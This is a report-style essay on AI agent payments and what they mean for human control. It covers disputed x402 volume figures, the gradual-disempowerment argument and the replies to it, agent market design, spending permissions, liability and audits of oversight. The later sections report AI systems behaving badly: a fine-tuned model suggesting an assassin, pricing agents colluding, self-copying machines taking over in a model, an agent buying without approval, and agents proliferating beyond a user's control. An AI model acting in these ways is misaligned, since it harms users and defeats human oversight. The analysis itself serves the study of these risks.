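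A few wallets still appeared to dominate that summer. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes one wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, or about 250,000 a day. That was roughly four-fifths of the payments Bitquery found on Base in August. On another blockchain, Polygon, a few hundred wallets made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. Together the two patterns accounted for 83 percent of the payments Bitquery attributed to agents, leaving about 2.2 million a month.

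### Why the totals differ

In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Noah Levine, a partner at the cryptocurrency investor a16z crypto, compares three figures for these payments over the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, a figure from x402's own website. The data company Allium found about $3 million on the blockchain. An analyst at another data company, Artemis, then removed wallets that traded with themselves or passed money in circles, which left $1.6 million. Levine calls most of the circulating numbers noise, even though he invests in this field and expects it to grow.

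Analysts disagree partly because they count different payments as x402. Other services, including shops and exchanges, use the same kind of signed authorisation. When Ling and colleagues dropped the requirement for a known facilitator, the number of payments they counted on Base rose by less than 3 percent, but the total value rose from $44.1 million to $772 million. Bitquery used a similarly broad rule on five blockchains and counted $2.59 billion for August 2026 alone. Of that, 88 percent went through one contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents.

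By contrast, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted only payments from known facilitators on Base. In the 30 days to early August, they found 11.64 million settlements worth $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents each. They describe this as an active market but did not remove circular payments. Their data contain 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, or about five sellers per buyer, which is odd for a market with many customers.

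Estimates also depend on which transactions are filtered out. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. A study Visa commissioned with Artemis excluded known test payments and wash trading (trading with oneself to inflate volume) and found 109.6 million transactions. Visa says the average transaction was a fraction of a cent, but its own totals work out at about 14 cents.

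| Analysis | Coverage | Value before filtering | Value after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | One 30-day period | $3 million | $1.6 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 to about September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Visa | Mainly Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to April 2026 | — | $15.0 million |

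Where both filtered and unfiltered totals are available, each filter removes about half the recorded value. The analysts used different tests, so their rough agreement is fairly good evidence that at least half the recorded value was not trade. It is weaker evidence about the rest, because a filter catches only the patterns its designer looked for. Unfiltered totals are also published with labels that present them as trade. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a widely available dataset, classifies every x402 settlement as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence.

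### Was it an agent, and what did it buy?

Even a genuine sale may not involve AI. A blockchain shows that the holder of a wallet's key signed a payment, but not what led to the signature. The web request and the delivery happen off the blockchain, so an agent that compares five data sellers and picks one leaves the same kind of record as a ten-line script that buys the same weather report every hour. Methods for catching bots don't help distinguish the two, because an AI agent is also automated, fast and likely to make many identical small payments.

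Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share from how payers behaved. In the looser test, a payer counted as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in price. The stricter test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public agent registry or have bought from more than one seller. Payers that passed the stricter test accounted for 0.6 percent of the filtered value, or about $154,000 since May 2025. Those that passed the looser test accounted for 7.5 percent, or about $1.9 million. Hodge acknowledges that the tests would miss an agent that always buys the same thing from one supplier at a fixed price.

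Ling and colleagues also found that payers in the fictitious group were active at almost the same rate around the clock, while customers of the advertised services mostly followed a daily rhythm. The daily rhythm suggests that people were starting the tasks even where software made the payments.

Agents mostly buy tools for software. According to Grigera Naón, they pay for current information, help from more capable AI models and security checks on code. Levine's examples include Firecrawl, which charges a cent per query for collecting data from websites, and Browserbase, which rents out browser sessions. Sales teams also use agents to buy potential customers' contact details at a few cents per request. In late 2025, however, much of the money went on speculation, which Hodge links largely to the creation of meme tokens. Most identifiable purchases are more like a metered subscription than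 one agent hiring another, because the seller can be an ordinary web service with a price list.

### What would settle the dispute

According to Ling and colleagues, either money reaching someone outside the payer's control or independent proof that the seller delivered would show real adoption. The best single measure would combine the two by adding up, each month, the value of purchases that agents chose and paid for and that sellers unconnected to the agents' principals delivered. Most of the records needed for this are not on the blockchain. Sellers know what they delivered, and the companies that run agents can check whether a model chose the purchase or a script repeated it.

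Auditors could begin with the busiest sellers. Bitquery found that only 4.6 percent of the 79,301 sellers on Base that received fewer than ten payments in July 2026 received any in August. About three-quarters of the roughly 1,300 that had received ten or more were still trading. Auditors could match a sample of these busier sellers' deliveries to the buyers' logs. If the buyers were mostly unrelated customers whose agents had chosen what to buy, that would be evidence of a real market, even if a small one. The growth in payments would be almost no evidence of demand from agents if it came mostly from scripts and sellers paying themselves. Visa and Mastercard could publish how many consumer purchases agents completed, separately from those they only influenced.

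## The case that agent markets would weaken human control

Even if agents shop and bargain well, people could end up with less say over how the economy runs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the best-known version of this worry. By disempowerment they mean that people lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens. Many accounts of AI catastrophe have AI systems suddenly seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control slowly, through ordinary decisions by firms and governments:

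1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The rest comes from dependence: firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI gets better at this work, competition pushes each firm and government to delegate more to it. A firm that has a person check every decision becomes slower than its rivals.
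4. People then earn and spend a smaller share of the total, so firms and governments have less reason to serve them.
5. These losses reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
6. Eventually people can no longer change course, although no AI has seized power and each one may have done what its own user asked.

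In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP and pay for labour about 60 percent, so people now provide most of the demand and much of the supply. AI agents could replace them by doing the work and choosing the purchases. People might still grow richer for a while as they made a smaller share of economic decisions. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

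### Would the owners stay in charge?

The argument's weakest step is from people's work losing its value to people losing control, because wages are only one source of income and agents have owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published in reply, argues that if agents earn no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital. If agents do earn wages, cheap copying could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any surplus heavily. On this view, a more likely danger is that a few people would hold most of the power. The paper's rough guess is that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times more likely than everyone losing power to AI that does what people want.

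*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) adds that people will still vote and make the law, and could use it to ban agents from critical industries or to let an agent-run business grow only as it builds a record of good behaviour.

Kulveit and colleagues' own historical example partly supports these replies. They point to "rentier states", whose governments get their money from oil and so depend less on their citizens. Power in these countries has stayed with a small group of people, which looks more like concentration of power than everyone losing control. But the comparison is limited because agents, unlike oil wells, would make many decisions.

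Both replies also assume a government that enforces ownership and taxes AI income for the public's benefit. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people living on state payments would depend more on the government, which would need them less. The replies are therefore stronger against the claim that everyone would lose control than against the claim that most people would.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, strike or vote for restrictions, which could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies and governments that gain from AI to weaken it.

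Delegation might also give people more control. Someone with a capable, honest agent might make fewer decisions and get more of what they want, but only if the agent is really pursuing that person's goals.

### What a trained agent is trying to do

Hadfield and Koh warn that "we cannot be sure what [AI agents] are optimizing". Developers reward a model for good behaviour during training, but no set of rewards covers every situation, just as no contract does. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write code with security holes. When a user described having trouble with their spouse, the model then suggested hiring an assassin, which it had not done before the training.

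In a large market, mistakes that are random and independent mostly cancel out. But if many agents make the same mistake, prices stop reflecting what people want. This could easily happen if millions of people relied on a few models, or if a seller found a trick that worked on all the models.

Agents can also reach a result that none of their principals asked for. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where such software came into use in 2017. The sellers may have been happy with the outcome, but their customers paid more.

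Ely and Szentes model a more extreme possibility, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some faulty machines copy themselves too quickly, and buyers can't perfectly tell them from sound ones. In every stable outcome in the model, the faulty machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. This is theory rather than a forecast, and it depends on the faulty machines being hard to identify.

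### Markets nobody planned

Tomašev and colleagues focus on the design of agent markets. They distinguish intentional markets, which someone designed for a purpose, from emergent ones, which grew up as people adopted agents. Markets can also be more or less permeable to the human economy. A research laboratory, for example, might build a sealed market in which agents trade with play money.

The researchers expect an unplanned, permeable market instead, because companies are already releasing agents and connecting them through shared protocols. No single company or government controls how permeable the market will be. A firm that kept its agents apart would lose business and gain little protection while other firms' agents stayed connected.

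Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a warning. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points that day, mostly within minutes, then quickly recovered much of the loss. They attribute the crash to automated trading programs reacting to one another faster than people could step in. They expect personal assistants to start bargaining at similar speeds, since an assistant that can negotiate more often may get a better deal.

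The comparison fits some agent markets better than others. Trading programs all watched the same prices, whereas an agent ordering food has little reason to react to one booking a hotel. The danger is greater where agents manage savings. If thousands of them responded to the same bad news by withdrawing the deposits they manage from a bank, it could lose its funding before its managers had met. Human approval would be too slow to help, but automatic pauses might be fast enough. American regulators found that a five-second pause in one futures market helped end the 2010 crash.

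### Separate money, credentials and equal budgets

As one remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose a currency that only agents use. People would oversee its exchange for ordinary money, so a crash among agents would be less likely to spread. The separation could never be complete, because agents must buy from ordinary businesses to be useful. Payment companies have so far used dollar stablecoins instead, which tie the agents' market more closely to the ordinary economy.

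A second remedy is a signed digital credential that a marketplace could issue to a seller's agent to certify its completed sales. A buyer's agent could check the signature. The buyer would still have to trust the marketplace, but the credential would be much harder to fake than today's public ratings. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules, and might outlaw trade with unregistered agents.

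The most ambitious proposal deals with inequality between principals. It adapts the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of giving everyone the same budget and auctioning the shared resources. The result is fair if it passes the "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits, and their agents bid on two items, an hour of time on a fast computer and access to a dataset. The price of each item rises until one agent drops out, and the other agent wins at that price. Unspent credits keep their value for later auctions.

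| Item | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Winner | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer time | 70 | 40 | Ana | 40 |
| Dataset | 30 | 60 | Ben | 30 |

Ana ends up with the computer time and 60 credits, together worth 130 to her. Ben's dataset and 70 remaining credits would be worth 100 to her. Ben values his own result at 130 and Ana's at 100. Neither envies the other, so the auction passes the test.

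Tomašev and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, that equal budgets don't make the agents equal, because a more capable agent may bid better or get more out of what it wins. Suppose Ben's weaker agent wrongly estimates that the dataset is worth only 20 to him. It drops out at 20, so Ana gets both items and keeps 40 credits. Ben has only his 100 credits, although what Ana ends up with would be worth 140 to him.

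Ben's agent would not detect the problem, because by its mistaken figures Ana's result is worth 100 to Ben, the same as his own. The researchers allow for a version of the envy test that uses the agents' judgments instead of the people's, and this auction would pass it. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents similarly got worse prices without noticing.

The scheme also leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one to bid for them. It needs proof that each account belongs to a different person, because someone with ten false identities would get ten budgets. Tomašev and colleagues mention one system that checks this by scanning people's irises and another that relies on acquaintances vouching for each other.

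### Permission to spend

Companies in 2026 mostly rely on simpler controls. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company's treasury keeps the funds and lets the agent spend them under rules on the amount, recipient and purpose. The company can withdraw this permission at any time, which it could not do under proposals for self-owning agents with their own wallets.

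Retailers and payment processors are building similar limits. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October Walmart announced "Agent Profiles", which let customers cap an agent's spending and require their approval before it completes a purchase. The same article reports that the payments processor FIS favours giving agents virtual cards that would work only up to a set amount and only with approved sellers. The signed mandates in Google's AP2 show a merchant what the buyer authorised.

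A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose, but it doesn't make the agent choose well. An agent allowed to spend $200 on a hotel can book a bad one for $199 every week. Caps on individual agents also don't stop thousands of agents from making the same move at once.

Businesses usually prevent fraud by splitting up purchases, so that one employee orders the goods, another approves the invoice and a third pays it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can combine all these roles in one identity. A list of approved sellers offers little protection if the agent that pays them can also add names to the list.

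The largest American banks are stricter. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that four of them block outside agents that log in with a customer's details. Citigroup still lets some services read account data, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

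These refusals give some support to Jedlička's view that institutions can resist delegation. But the banks also have a commercial motive, since they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Their behaviour shows that firms will restrict agents when agents threaten their income. Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns the opposite case, in which a firm saves money by delegating and loses customers if it doesn't.

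### Who pays for an agent's mistake

In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31, including delivery, without asking him first. An agent could also buy a car or a year's supply of steel without asking.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every American state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A principal therefore can't escape a purchase just because an agent made it. It is harder to determine whether the principal, the company that built the agent, the seller or the bank bears the loss when the agent ignored its instructions. Albu describes liability for payments authorised by AI as unresolved, and Bank of America is keeping its restrictions while it works out rules for assigning liability.

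Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has been clearer about the firms it regulates. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Firms that use agents, and their senior managers, remain responsible for meeting their regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026) reports that companies that build agents may need a licence too, even if they call themselves technology providers. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments at speed. These duties make clear whom a regulator can hold responsible, but they don't settle every dispute between a customer and a shop.

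Any such rule requires someone to trace the purchase to a person, which becomes difficult when agents hire other agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents has connected him to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

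Hadfield and Koh ask how the law should redraw the boundaries of firms for an agent economy, and what legal infrastructure would give agents a reason to behave well. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An action would be legally valid only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which would let investigators trace it to the owners. Businesses would have to check the certificate before dealing with an agent, much as banks check their customers' identities.

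The proposal is also meant to influence the agents directly. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, so the threat of losing them in a lawsuit should make it more careful. This is plausible for an agent that manages a business for years, but much less so for one that exists for ten minutes to buy a dataset and has nothing to lose.

An A-corp would also hold assets, whereas the treasuries and card companies are trying to keep agents from holding money. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps could come to control much of the economy, but they think governments could see and tax their wealth. Permissioned funds are the safer choice while agents make small purchases for an identifiable principal. The case for A-corps would be stronger if agents ran whole businesses with little supervision, though by then much of the delegation that worries Kulveit and colleagues would already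 have happened.

### Checking whether oversight keeps up

Most of these controls are new and the trade they govern is still small, so their success is weak evidence of how well they would work at a thousand times the volume. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions they make. Both figures would be useful, but a company could report that a person approved every purchase even if that person approved 4,000 a day, too many to review carefully.

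A better test would be for auditors to slip bad orders into an agent's work, such as an overpriced part from an approved seller, and count how many the company stopped before paying. They would repeat the test as the number of purchases grew. Oversight would be keeping up if the company caught about the same share of bad orders at a million purchases a day as at a thousand. Auditors could also pick disputed payments at random and see how often and how quickly they could trace each one to a person responsible for it.

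Researchers could test the claim about competition by comparing similar firms that differ in how much they let agents spend without approval. If the stricter firms steadily lost customers to the others, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' third step, and voluntary limits would probably not last. If the stricter firms kept up, perhaps because they avoided expensive mistakes, competition would be a much weaker reason to expect people to lose control.
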